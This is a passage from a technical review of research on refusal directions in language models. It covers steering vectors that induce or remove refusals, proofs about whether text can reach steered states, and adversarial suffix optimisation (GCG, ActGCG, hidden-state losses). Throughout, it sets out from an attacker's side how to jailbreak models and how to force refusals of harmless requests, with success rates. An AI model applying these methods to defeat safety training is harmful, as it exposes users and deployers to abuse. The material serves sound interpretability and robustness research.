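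*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a 2024 forum post by the same researchers that preceded the paper, describes a slightly different edit. They set each harmless state's component along $\hat r$ to the average for harmful prompts, so every state ended at the same value on that axis. This also induced refusals, even though they had selected the direction only for its ability to remove them. The researchers called the result unsurprising and cited earlier work in which adding a harmfulness direction raised refusals of harmless prompts by eight percentage points in Vicuna 13B. Later researchers found much larger effects with refusal vectors.

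### How often the edit works

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) later repeated the experiment in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, adding mean-difference vectors to three newer models and testing each on 100 harmless Alpaca prompts. Gemma 2 2B refused all 100, Llama 3.2 3B refused 97 and Qwen 3 8B refused 98.

An independent replication on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct found refusals on 99 of 100 harmless prompts after the edit. The phrase search had flagged 15 replies before the edit, but the replicator read them and found no real refusals. In most of the examples given, the model had pointed out that a list or article mentioned in the prompt was missing. With a vector rescaled to a length of 20, the model repeated "prohibited" for its entire reply, whatever the request. A phrase count alone can therefore count a request for missing material as a refusal or fail to detect a complete breakdown.

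The size of the effect depends on the model and on the kind of refusal. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals for safety. Adding the direction for either kind generally made models refuse more of the prompts they otherwise accepted. The effect was large in Llama models, moderate in Qwen models and smaller in Gemma models. The type of direction also influenced the reason the model gave for declining, so an attacker who cares how the refusal reads would need to choose exemplars accordingly.

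The edit can also be quite specific. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports a control on WMDP, a benchmark of questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Deleting the direction made the model less likely to refuse open-ended questions, most of which it had refused before, but left the probability of the correct letter essentially unchanged on multiple-choice versions. This suggests that the deletion affects the model's willingness to answer more than its knowledge.

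*Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) concludes that refusal in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, depends jointly on the hidden states and the written reasoning. The researchers tested 100 harmful requests that such models had refused. Steering away from refusal worked less well when they kept the original chain of thought than when the model could rewrite it under the edit. To measure the influence of the chain of thought alone, they also took a compliant one written under steering and supplied it with the steering switched off. These tests removed refusals, so they don't establish whether written reasoning makes refusals equally hard to induce. It plausibly could, if the model has already written that a request is harmless. Cheng and colleagues avoided the question by running Qwen 3 with its thinking mode off.

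### Harmfulness and refusal as separate directions

Gemma's yoga reply contained both a refusal and a claim that yoga was dangerous, which leaves it unclear what the vector represents. The edit may have made the model treat the request as harmful. It may instead have made the model start with "I am unable to", and the model then continued with the sort of justification that usually follows those words.

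Arditi and colleagues leave this open, and concede that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger". One of their side experiments supports that reading. They ran harmful and harmless prompts through base models, which have had no refusal training, and compared the hidden states with the refusal direction from the matching chat model. The hidden states for harmful prompts aligned strongly with that direction. Since base models don't refuse harmful requests, the direction must have represented something else before safety training tied it to refusal.

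Zhao and colleagues tried to separate harmfulness from refusal. They computed a harmfulness direction as the difference between the centres of the harmful and harmless clusters at the last token of the instruction, and compared its effects with those of a refusal direction. Adding either direction made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models refuse harmless instructions. Refusals alone therefore couldn't distinguish the two, so the researchers needed a task on which their effects would differ.

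The reply-inversion test adds a question after each instruction, asking the model to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise. A harmful request normally leads to a negative reply, but here it should lead to an affirmative one. Unedited models answered "No" for harmless instructions. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

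The harmfulness result is more convincing than the refusal result. A vector that only encouraged refusal should have made "Certainly" less likely, yet the harmfulness vector produced it. The refusal result is harder to interpret because the model's answer was already "No", so the vector might have reinforced that answer or had no effect in this format. "No" also isn't really a refusal here, since it answers the question. Still, the contrast is good evidence that the two vectors do different things. *HARC* (2026) also treats harmfulness and refusal as separable directions, and proposes training that ties them together.

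This matters for anyone who builds a target from exemplars. As a simplified model, suppose each state is the sum of a shared offset $b$, a harmfulness vector $u$ if the request is harmful, and a refusal vector $v$ if the model will refuse:

$$h = b + Hu + Rv$$

Here $H$ and $R$ are each 0 or 1. Different pairs of exemplar sets then give different directions:

| First set of exemplars | Set subtracted from it | Difference between the means |
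|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | Harmless, answered | $u+v$ |
| Harmless, refused | Harmless, answered | $v$ |
| Harmful, answered | Harmless, answered | $u$ |

The usual recipe, in the first row, mixes the two vectors. Arditi and colleagues chose their harmful exemplars by content. They describe filtering the validation and test prompts by refusal score, but not the exemplars they averaged. Since the models refused nearly all harmful requests, such a filter would have removed few exemplars and wouldn't have separated $u$ from $v$. To separate them, an attacker needs harmful prompts that the model accepts or harmless prompts that it refuses, and these are scarcer.

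The mixture also depends on the token position. Given how the hidden states clustered in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, $u$ should dominate at the end of the instruction and $v$ at the end of the template. An attacker who takes the mean at the last template token therefore removes some of the harmfulness, even with ordinary exemplars.

A target that mixes the two directions isn't necessarily bad, since both can cause refusal. But a hidden-state loss built on it rewards inputs that make a request look harmful as well as inputs that trigger a refusal, and these may be quite different texts. If the attacker only wants the model to decline, part of the target is unnecessary.

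### What happens after the vector is added

To find out how a vector causes refusal, Cheng and colleagues traced its effect through the later layers with activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another. They ran each model on the same text with and without steering. For each connection between components, they estimated how much the difference in the values passed along it contributed to the refusal. They measured refusal as the gap between the scores of the token that the steered model preferred and the token that the unsteered model preferred.

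They then kept only the most important connections, set the rest to their unsteered values, and checked how much of the effect survived. If $m(C)$ is the score gap with only the connections in $C$ steered, then

$$\text{faithfulness}(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\emptyset)}{m(M)-m(\emptyset)}$$

where $M$ is the full set of connections and $\emptyset$ is the empty set. A faithfulness of 1 means that $C$ recovers the entire effect. In Gemma 2 2B, 900 of 8,790 connections were enough to reach 0.85. The other two models needed 11% and 8% of theirs. The connections left out had almost no effect by themselves.

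Steering could change two parts of attention: how much each token draws from the others and what information it receives from them. The researchers froze each part in turn at its unsteered values. In a third test, they removed the steering vector from the input to every MLP. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that each model still refused.

| Edit to the steered model | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B |
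|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 97% | 98% |
| Freeze where attention looks | 97% | 86% | 93% |
| Freeze what attention carries | 43% | 1% | 51% |
| Remove the vector from MLP inputs | 71% | 47% | 38% |

The refusal vector works mostly by changing the information that tokens pass on, and its effect barely depends on redirecting attention. Cheng and colleagues also examined what individual attention heads, the parallel units within an attention step, do to the vector. They converted the results into vocabulary words and found terms such as "prohibition" and "forbidding" alongside words about harm. This is consistent with the usual method of computing the vector, which mixes refusal with harmfulness.

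The researchers kept the vector's coordinates with the largest estimated effect per unit of change and set the rest to zero. They could zero about 85% of the coordinates in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama and retain most of the steering performance. In an extreme case on Llama, a vector with only nine non-zero coordinates out of 3,072 lost about five percentage points of success at removing refusals on one benchmark. A squared-distance loss weights all 3,072 coordinates equally, so a search that minimises it may mostly adjust coordinates that hardly affect refusal. An attacker could measure distance on the influential coordinates alone, though choosing them requires gradients from a steered model.

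### One direction or several

The phrase "a single direction" can mean that one direction is enough to control refusal, or that no other direction can control it. Arditi and colleagues' experiments support the first claim, but several later studies provide evidence against the second.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for vectors by gradient descent instead of averaging examples. Their loss favoured vectors that caused refusal of harmless prompts when added and removed refusal of harmful ones when deleted, and it penalised deletions that changed answers to harmless prompts. On 128 harmless instructions, the resulting vectors induced refusal slightly more often than the mean difference in most of the seven models tested. Deleting them also reduced accuracy less on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions.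 The drop was 40% smaller on average than with the mean difference.

The mean difference could also be hard to use. In Qwen 2.5 7B, only one combination of layer and token gave a vector that induced refusal with acceptably small side effects. An attacker who picks a layer and token by habit could easily build a target that has no effect.

Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of refusal directions. They trained a set of perpendicular unit vectors $b_1,\dots,b_N$ such that every combination with non-negative weights would control refusal:

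$$r=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i b_i,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0$$

The set of all such combinations is a cone. To test one, the researchers drew 256 random directions from inside it and deleted each in turn. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in every model, though the weakest directions became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, less so in larger models. Adding directions from the cones also induced refusal, so an attacker could aim along infinitely many directions.

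Perpendicular refusal directions might still all feed the same mechanism, because later layers can mix them. When Wollschläger and colleagues deleted one of two such directions, the other also became weaker in later layers. They therefore required that deleting either direction leave the states' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions came close to meeting this requirement and still controlled refusal, though each new one was less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting four or more of them together removed refusals more effectively than deleting the mean difference.

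A model could have several independent refusal mechanisms and still stop refusing when researchers delete one direction, if it refuses only when the combined signal passes a threshold. Suppose a model refuses when two signals add up to more than 4, and a harmful request contributes 3 to each. Deleting either signal leaves 3, so the model answers. On a harmless request both signals are near zero, and adding 5 to either one causes a refusal, so in both cases an attacker needs to control only one signal.

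A weakness of this evidence is that the researchers used the mean-difference direction to generate their training targets, adding it to produce the example refusals and deleting it to produce the example answers. They therefore trained the new directions to reproduce its effects, and they acknowledge that sharing targets may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be.

Different kinds of refusal also give different directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 categories and found typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, with several pairs close to perpendicular. Yet steering with any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core of features that all the categories share, plus features specific to each category that shape the style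 of the refusal. A forum post, *Experiments on refusal shape in LLMs*, also found a different direction for each of three categories, but it used only ten harmful and ten harmless prompts per category, so noise and topic could explain much of the difference.

Cheng and colleagues' work helps reconcile these results. They trained two further steering vectors by different methods. The cosine similarities between vectors were 0.10 to 0.42, but the vectors acted through largely the same connections, with overlaps of roughly 90% or more, and the connections identified for one vector also transmitted the effect of another. Vectors that point in very different directions can therefore lead to the same later computation, so an attacker can't rule out a refusal on the basis of a low cosine with the refusal direction.

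In the replication on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, deletion had the strongest effect at layer 12. Deleting layer 12's direction at every layer made the model comply with 97% of harmful requests. Deleting each layer's own direction also gave 97%, and doing so everywhere except layer 12 gave 98%, so removing refusal did not require an edit at layer 12. However, the log-odds of a refusal opening fell to −3.67 with layer 12's direction and only to about −1 with the other two methods, so that direction had a stronger effect per layer.

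The replicator interpreted this as redundancy across layers. The evidence is suggestive, but the test that skipped layer 12 still edited the other 31. Because each layer adds to the existing state, neighbouring layers probably have similar refusal directions, and the edits at layers 11 and 13 may have removed most of what layer 12 would have contributed. Wollschläger and colleagues found that deleting mean-difference directions from several layers at once was no more effective than deleting one, which suggests those directions largely duplicate each other.

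### From an edited state to an input

Steering shows that certain changes to a hidden state cause refusal, but not that any input would produce those changes, because the researcher skips the part of the model that turns text into the state. Cheng and colleagues' map of important connections starts at the layer where they add the vector, since steering changes nothing in earlier layers. Arditi and colleagues also write in their forum post that they don't fully understand how the model computes the refusal direction from harmful text.

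The edit can also do more than a suffix can do directly. In these experiments, the researchers add the vector at every token, including the user's own words. Cheng and colleagues also add it at each new token of the reply, so it keeps pushing the model toward refusal throughout. An attacker's suffix can't change the states of the words before it, and it affects the template and the reply only through attention. A search that matches the target at one token therefore reproduces only a small part of the edit.

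Edited states may also be unlike any that real prompts produce. Arditi and colleagues saw signs of this when they subtracted the refusal vector from harmless prompts. Llama-3 8B's average loss on its own normal replies rose from 0.195 to 0.441, compared with 0.213 when they only deleted the direction. They suggest that subtraction pushes harmless states outside their usual range. Adding the vector to a harmless state is less extreme because it moves the state toward values that harmful prompts produce, but it pairs those values with harmless content, a combination that could be rare.

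In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the harmless instructions that models refused by mistake had hidden states close to the refused cluster, so ordinary text can produce such states, at least approximately, without any edit. This is some reason to think an attacker could do the same on purpose, but it doesn't follow that every harmless request has a suffix that would work.

None of these experiments tested the negated clean state as a target, so the success of refusal steering is not evidence of how a model would behave with that target.

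## Whether any text can produce the target state

An attacker who can only enter text has to find words that produce the target state. Almost certainly no words produce it exactly, but sometimes there are words that produce a state close enough to change the model's answer.

### Why an average can be out of reach

Suppose the hidden states that prompts can produce all lie on a half circle of radius 1, and three refused prompts produce the states $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,0)$. Their mean is $(0,\tfrac13)$, which is two thirds of a unit from the nearest point on the curve, $(0,1)$. No prompt can produce this mean, even though each of the three states came from a real prompt.

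A mean is also shorter than its exemplars typically are, because

$$\frac1n\sum_{i}\|h(p_i)\|^2=\|m\|^2+\frac1n\sum_{i}\|h(p_i)-m\|^2$$

In the example this gives $1=\tfrac19+\tfrac89$. The more the exemplars differ from one another, the more length the average loses.

A language model's hidden states can lie on a curved surface. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares moving a state in a straight line with moving it along that surface. Moving in a straight line led to outputs far from those of an unedited model, while following the surface kept them close. A mean of hidden states can also lie off the surface, because averaging combines states along straight lines.

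Using text restricts the reachable states further, because prompts produce only separate points on a continuous surface. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000 one-token prompts and 2.5 billion two-token prompts, and longer prompts add more points without filling the surface.

### From distinct prompts to unreachable states

The proof that steered states are unreachable builds on earlier work by Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025). In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, they proved that two different prompts almost never give the same hidden state at their last token. They fix the two prompts and treat the squared distance between their states as a function of the model's parameters $\theta$. This function is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. A real-analytic function that isn't zero everywhere is zero only on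 a set of measure zero, so randomly drawn parameters fall in that set with probability zero. The proof therefore only needs one choice of parameters that gives the two prompts different states.

Developers draw a model's starting parameters at random, and Nikolaou and colleagues show that gradient descent can't move them onto such a set, so the result also holds for trained models. They found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six models. The proof requires smooth activation functions, and someone could still build a collision by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding.

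Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, apply this method to steering. They add a vector $v$, scaled by $\lambda$, at every token, so each steered state also depends on the steered states before it:

$$\tilde h_i = F\big(\tilde h_{<i},\, s_i;\,\theta\big)+\lambda v$$

Here $F$ is the model's ordinary computation up to the chosen layer and $s_i$ is the current token. Now take any other prompt, and let $h'_k$ be its unedited state at position $k$. The function

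$$g(\theta)=\|h'_k-\tilde h_i\|^2$$

is zero only if that prompt reproduces the steered state. For a randomly drawn $v$, $g$ also depends on $v$, and it can't be zero everywhere, because at $v=0$ it is just the distance between two prompts. The probability of a match is therefore zero. A context window holds only finitely many prompts, so this is true of all of them at once.

Real steering vectors are computed from the model, not drawn at random. A difference of means changes with $\theta$, so adding it might conceivably always produce some other prompt's state. Mishra and colleagues rule this out by constructing, for each way in which two prompts can differ, parameters that make $g$ positive. They assume that the exemplars vary in length and that no position holds the same token in every exemplar. Chat prompts violate the second assumption because the template puts identical tokens at the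 start and end of each one. The problem looks fixable because identical final tokens contribute equally to both means and cancel in the difference.

Someone could also choose a vector specifically to reproduce another prompt's state at one token. Mishra and colleagues prove that the two runs then separate at the next token, again with probability one.

These theorems don't cover the refusal mean or the negated clean state, because neither is a steered state, but the same method does. For the negated target, the function to examine is $\|h_\theta(s')+h_\theta(p_0)\|^2$, where $s'$ is any candidate prompt and $p_0$ is the original input. If every token has the same non-zero embedding $e$ and all other parameters are zero, the layers add nothing, both prompts have the state $e$, and the function equals $\|2e\|^2 > 0$.

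For the refusal mean, suppose that the exemplars have at least two different lengths and that the model has a learned embedding for each position. If the embedding of the candidate's last position is $e$ and everything else is zero, the candidate's state is $e$. Exemplars of other lengths have state zero, so the mean is only a fraction of $e$. So with probability one, no text produces either target exactly.

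An unreachable state can still be indistinguishable, for practical purposes, from the state of an ordinary prompt, because the theorem for random vectors holds for a vector of any length, including one too short to change a single word of the answer. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work. Their proofs treat hidden states as exact real numbers, although computers round them. The proofs also don't cover soft tokens, which are optimised embeddings that need not correspond to any word.

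### Searches that failed

Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts in three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They steered each model away from refusal on ten harmful requests, and toward an "evil" persona on ten ordinary questions. Their main search used SipIt, Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm for recovering a prompt from its hidden states. SipIt tries vocabulary tokens at the first position until one reproduces the state there, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position.

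SipIt recovered the original prompts from unedited states, but with steered states it failed at the first token for every prompt and model. When the researchers took the closest token at each position instead, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model answered it as it would without steering. In the models where they varied the vector's strength, the closest text stayed near the original even at high strengths.

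This is more informative to an attacker than the theorem. The text closest to a steered state can completely lack the steered behaviour, so reducing the distance may lead back to the starting point. However, SipIt searches only prompts of the original length and chooses tokens one at a time, so a longer prompt could still come closer.

A control experiment shows that such searches can succeed when the target comes from real text. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) tried to recover ten-token prompts from GPT-2's last-layer states. At each position they optimised a continuous embedding, then chose a real token. They recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly, and 97.5% with more optimisation steps and more candidate tokens. But they had a target state for every position, so they could solve for one token at a time. An attacker with a single target at the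 last template token has no targets for the earlier positions, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the last state alone as an open problem.

Mishra and colleagues tried several other searches:

- They put up to 64 examples of harmful questions and compliant answers before the request. In a Llama model, 32 or more examples often overcame refusal, yet the hidden states moved farther from the steered ones as the number of examples grew.
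- An automatic prompt-rewriting method produced instructions that quoted part of the steered answer. In the example they give, the model still refused.
- They told a model to copy the steered answer word for word. It did so, but its hidden states still didn't match.
- They optimised between 1 and 15 soft tokens placed before the request. These didn't reproduce the steered answers, and neither did the nearest real tokens.

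The copying test separates state from behaviour most clearly, because the output was identical while the hidden states differed. Another experiment also shows this separation, using a simple text attack that leads the model to open its reply with an affirmative word. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the attack raised the success rate from 39.7% to 98.1%, compared with 100% for steering. In a model trained to resist disturbances to its hidden states, the text attack never worked, while steering still worked 91% of the time. These success rates were measured by phrase matching, so they reflect the absence of stock refusals rather than the harmfulness of the answers.

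### Matching one attention head

Text and steering can have exactly the same effect on a small part of the model. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, called values, from earlier tokens. Zhu and Zhu (2026) ask in *One Token Can Be Enough* whether editing one existing token can change this output exactly as adding a prompt token would.

Suppose the existing token has weight $a$ and value $u$, and the added token would have weight $a_p$ and value $u_p$. The edited token can stand in for both if its new weight and value are

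$$a' = a+a_p,\qquad u'=\frac{a\,u+a_p\,u_p}{a+a_p}$$

The edit has to set the weight and the value independently. This is possible if some direction in the hidden state affects the weight but not the value, which is Zhu and Zhu's condition. The same edit works for a whole family of states at the reading token. For states outside that family, the error grows at most in proportion to their distance from it.

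Zhu and Zhu start from a prompt token and find an edit that imitates it. An attacker needs the reverse, a prompt that imitates a given edit, and many edits may have no such prompt. Zhu and Zhu also hold the other tokens' states fixed and consider only one layer, so whether the equivalence holds for the full model remains open.

### A suffix that imitates a steering vector

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* presents an attack method, ActGCG, that keeps GCG's search over tokens but replaces the loss on output words with a loss on hidden states. The states come from the "filler" positions, which hold the template tokens between the user's request and the model's reply. These tokens are the same for every prompt.

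To build the target, the method runs the plain prompt and adds a steering vector at each filler position in four layers. It then looks for a suffix $s$ that gives the unedited model similar states:

$$L(s)=\sum_{\ell\in\mathcal L}\ \sum_{j\in\mathcal F}\big\|h_{\ell,j}(x\,\|\,s)-t_{\ell,j}\big\|^2$$

Here $\mathcal L$ is the set of four layers, $\mathcal F$ the set of filler positions, $x\,\|\,s$ the prompt followed by the suffix, and $t_{\ell,j}$ the target state. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the four are 10, 14, 18 and 22.

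The thesis tests two behaviours. One vector makes the model answer English prompts in German, and the other steers it away from refusing harmful requests. For Gemma-2-2B, the thesis also measures what the vector achieves when added directly at the filler positions, which shows how much of the effect the text recovers:

| Measure of success in Gemma-2-2B | Vector added directly | ActGCG suffix | GCG suffix aimed at output words |
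|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is in German (30 prompts) | 90.0% | 86.7% | 36.7% |
| Answer contains no refusal phrase (22 prompts) | 81.8% | 90.9% | 36.4% |
| Classifier judges the answer harmful (22 prompts) | 50.0% | 27.3% | 13.6% |

For German, the suffix recovered nearly the whole effect, with 26 successes against the vector's 27. The other three models answered in German on 96.7% or 100% of prompts. For refusal, the suffix removed the stock phrases slightly more often than the vector did, but produced only 6 harmful answers, against the vector's 11. Both cases used the same kind of target and loss, and the thesis reports no strong difference in how far the losses fell. A close match at the filler positions therefore doesn't guarantee the behaviour.

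ActGCG wasn't always the better attack, either. In Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary GCG produced harmful answers to 11 of the 22 requests (50%) and ActGCG to 9 (40.9%), a difference of only two requests.

One suffix can also work on many requests. In the thesis, a single suffix optimised on 20 prompts produced German answers to 30 new prompts between 73.3% and 96.7% of the time, depending on the model. This suggests that an attacker might be able to use one suffix to move every request toward a shared target such as the refusal mean.

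The reverse test also worked to some extent. The thesis averaged the shifts that the Gemma suffixes had caused in the filler states and added the resulting vector directly. At the higher of two strengths, the vector produced German answers on 80% of prompts. The suffixes evidently caused German answers through a shared effect on the hidden states.

### The gap between continuous and discrete solutions

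To measure the effect of restricting the search to real tokens, the thesis also optimised soft suffixes against the same target. With a weaker German vector, soft suffixes produced German answers on 96.7% of prompts in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 53.3% for real tokens. In Qwen3-1.7B, the figures were 93.3% and 80.0%. The target states were therefore more useful than the real-token results suggested.

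Doubling the vector's strength reversed the ordering in Qwen3-1.7B. Soft suffixes fell to 70.0% because the model often returned nothing, while discrete suffixes, which are made of real tokens, reached 96.7%. The thesis suggests that the stronger vector drove the states to extreme values. If so, discrete suffixes may have done better because text could not match a bad target as closely.

A soft suffix is also hard to turn into words. In the thesis, none of the suffixes produced a German answer after each soft token was replaced with the nearest vocabulary token. Słowikowski and Majewski saw a milder form of the problem, in which some embeddings reached the target state but still led to the wrong token. Most of these errors involved common function words, whose embeddings have many close neighbours. Checking more neighbours fixed most of them, but Słowikowski and Majewski were choosing one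 token at a time, usually with the correct earlier tokens in place. Rounding a whole suffix changes every token at once, so the errors can compound.

Fort (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, measured how control grows with the number of tokens attacked. Fort changed the embeddings of the first $a$ tokens of a random context and tried to force the model to output a random sequence exactly. The longest sequence that succeeded half the time grew in proportion to $a$:

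$$t_{\max}=\kappa a$$

The constant $\kappa$ is the number of output tokens controlled per attacked token. With continuous changes, it was about 24 in the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters, and more than 100 in the two Pythia models with over a billion. It was only about 43 and 78 in two Phi models with 1.3 billion parameters. Fort also tried replacing real tokens in the smallest Pythia model. This gave a $\kappa$ of only about 0.12, so forcing one output token took roughly eight input tokens. Continuous changes gave about 200 times as much control per attacked token.

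The difference in bits explains most of this gap. An embedding in that model has 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits, while a choice from its vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens carries just under 16 bits. That predicts a ratio of about 500, so text gave more control per bit than embeddings did. Fort suggests this is because the model learned from tokens rather than arbitrary vectors.

Fort measured control over output words rather than hidden states, but a similar count limits which hidden states a suffix can produce. A state with 512 coordinates has $2^{512}$ possible patterns of plus and minus signs. At just under 16 bits per token, a suffix needs at least 33 tokens before there are as many suffixes as patterns. A shorter suffix may still produce one particular pattern, such as the reverse of the clean state's, but it isn't guaranteed to.

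Some attackers aren't limited to text. Fort points out that systems that accept images, or insert retrieved documents as vectors, feed continuous inputs into the model alongside text. An attacker who controls an image might be able to reach a hidden-state target that no text can approach.

### How much depends on the optimiser

A failed search could also mean that the optimiser was poor. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 optimisers on four chat models, using 15 harmful instructions with three random starts each. They gave every optimiser the same compute limit and ranked them by the lowest loss each reached on an affirmative opening.

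PAL and MAC, two variants of GCG, had the best average ranks. PAL changes how GCG samples candidates, and MAC carries over gradient information from earlier rounds. Only PAL's lead over GCG was statistically significant. Methods that optimise continuous vectors and then project them onto tokens ranked well below GCG, which fits the failure, reported in the thesis, to convert soft suffixes into text.

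A version of PAL that replaces the gradient with random numbers performed about as well as GCG, so much of these methods' success comes from trying many swaps and keeping the best one. A search that uses the negated clean target and starts at the clean state has no gradient in its first round, but this result suggests that it can still make progress with random swaps. However, the comparison used a loss on output words, so it doesn't show that random swaps work equally well for a loss on hidden states.

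Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the comparison with a target much like the refusal mean. Search engines often use embedding models, which turn a text into one vector, to return the passages whose vectors are most similar to the query's. The researchers averaged the embeddings of many queries about one topic and appended optimised text to a malicious passage to increase its embedding's cosine similarity to that average. They tested four embedding models on eight topics with three random starts each.

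The ranking of the optimisers barely changed between the two comparisons (rank correlation 0.94), and PAL, MAC and GCG again led. Optimisers that reached a lower loss also got their passages into the top ten results for more queries, including queries left out of the average. So bringing text closer to an average of hidden representations can be useful even when the text doesn't match it.

Chat models are a harder case than search engines. A search engine ranks passages by their similarity to the query, so a passage succeeds once it is more similar than its competitors. A chat model has no such rule, and its later layers process the state further, so the attacker has to find out by experiment how close to the target the state must be.

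### Exact state, nearby state, same behaviour

Mishra and colleagues' theorem concerns exact states, so their caption's claim that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt" overstates it. The ActGCG thesis concludes that text can produce the same behaviour as a steering vector. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the thesis never claims an exact match, and its German results show that a near match can be enough. Mishra and colleagues' own text attack also shows that a prompt can overcome refusal without imitating the steered states.

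The results with soft tokens are harder to reconcile, since soft prefixes failed for Mishra and colleagues while soft suffixes worked well in the thesis. Mishra and colleagues steered every token of the request and compared the answers the prefixes produced with particular steered answers, whereas the thesis steered only the filler positions and accepted any answer in German. In the thesis, real-token prefixes optimised for Gemma-2-2B produced German on 60.0% of prompts when the target covered only the filler positions, but on 33.3% when it also covered the request. The number of positions that must match probably explains part of the disagreement.

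The mean refusal state is harder to reach than the targets used in ActGCG. The thesis built those targets by adding a vector to each prompt's own hidden states, so they kept the content of the request. The mean refusal state replaces that content with an average, so a suffix would have to remove the request's content to reach it. Adding the refusal direction to the clean state gives a target closer to the ones that worked, though the thesis tested only the removal of refusals.

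For the refusal mean, the exemplars' typical distance from their own average at least gives a standard for how close is close enough. If a suffix brings a harmless request within that distance, the request is as close to the mean as real refused prompts typically are, though it may not have moved along the directions that cause refusal.

The negated clean state has no examples to provide such a benchmark. If every ordinary state has a component of at least $\beta$ along the model's shared offset, then the negated target has a component of $-\beta$ or lower, and any text produces a state at least $2\beta$ away from it. In a model with a large offset, even the best possible suffix would leave the state far from the target, and the attack would have to rely on the effects of moving the state part of the way.

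## Experiments that optimise text against the refusal direction

Most researchers who have optimised text with a hidden-state loss were after jailbreaks, so they searched for inputs that lower refusal. An attacker who wants refusals can use the same model, direction and search procedure and change only the sign of the loss:

$$L_{\text{comply}}(s)=\langle h(x\,\|\,s),\hat r\rangle,\qquad L_{\text{refuse}}(s)=-\langle h(x\,\|\,s),\hat r\rangle$$

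Here $L_{\text{refuse}}$ is the projection loss, applied to the hidden state of the prompt $x$ followed by the suffix $s$. The jailbreak experiments show whether a search over real tokens can move a state along this direction, and whether the model's answer changes when the state moves.

### Whether the loss helps the search

In an early attempt, *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, Lin, He and colleagues (2024) recorded the last-layer hidden states of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts and reduced them to the two dimensions in which they varied most. In the Llama models, harmful and harmless prompts formed separate clusters, and successful jailbreaks lay closer to the harmless cluster than failed ones did. Lin and colleagues then used GCG to maximise a prompt's movement along the line from the centre of the harmful cluster to the centre of the harmless one.

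They tested this on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench and scored the replies with the HarmBench judge, a language model trained to decide whether a reply carries out a harmful request. Success rose from 41% to 69% on Llama-2-7B and from 26% to 62% on Llama-2-13B. It also rose on Gemma 7B, from 62% to 81%, even though that model's two clusters overlapped heavily. The objective was much less effective with AutoDAN, an attack that evolves whole prompts with a genetic algorithm. It raised success slightly on two models and lowered it from 60% to 46% on Gemma 7B. Lin and colleagues explain that AutoDAN relies more on random search than on minimising its loss, so a better loss makes little difference.

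Their measurements also show that movement along the direction isn't enough for an attack to succeed. On Llama-2-7B, the centre of ordinary GCG's successful prompts was 45.5 units from the harmless centre, while the centre of the new objective's failed prompts was only 32.6 units away. A typical failure with the new objective had therefore moved farther than a typical success with ordinary GCG. Lin and colleagues counted off-topic answers as failures, so in some of these cases the model may have stopped refusing without answering the request.

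Fu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak LLMs through Internal Stance Manipulation*, first looked for the hidden states that cause refusal. They paired 20 harmful prompts with 20 harmless ones, all in the form "Write a tutorial on how to" followed by a verb and a noun. For each pair, they replaced one hidden state in the harmless run with the corresponding state from the harmful run, then compared the probabilities of "I", which opens a refusal, and "Sure". Replacing a single state at a template token in the middle layers could make "I" up to 60 percentage points more likely than "Sure". The last template token had a strong effect in all four models, and in Vicuna it was the only one that did.

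This is one of the few results here about refusals of harmless prompts. It is also informative about targets because the inserted states came from real text, unlike a steered state or an average. But Fu and colleagues measured only the first word of the reply, and the inserted state also contained whatever the model had encoded about the harmful request.

Their attack adds two losses:

$$L(s)=-\big\langle h(x\,\|\,s)-h(x),\,e\big\rangle-\alpha\log P\big(\hat y\mid x\,\|\,s\big)$$

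The unit vector $e$ points from the average state of harmful prompts to that of harmless ones, so it is $-\hat r$. Since $h(x)$ doesn't depend on the suffix, the first term has the same gradient as $L_{\text{comply}}$. The second term is GCG's usual loss on an affirmative opening $\hat y$ that repeats the request, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. Fu and colleagues added it because the first term alone often produced answers unrelated to the request. They think the direction had picked up irrelevant content from the sample prompts.

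On Llama-2-7B and AdvBench, the combined loss succeeded on 91.7% of requests by the HarmBench judge, compared with 66.3% for the method of Lin and colleagues and 47.8% for GCG. On Mistral and Vicuna, all three came close to 100%. Longer searches reduced the advantage, as the following results on AdvBench show:

| Model and search length | GCG | Lin and colleagues | Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
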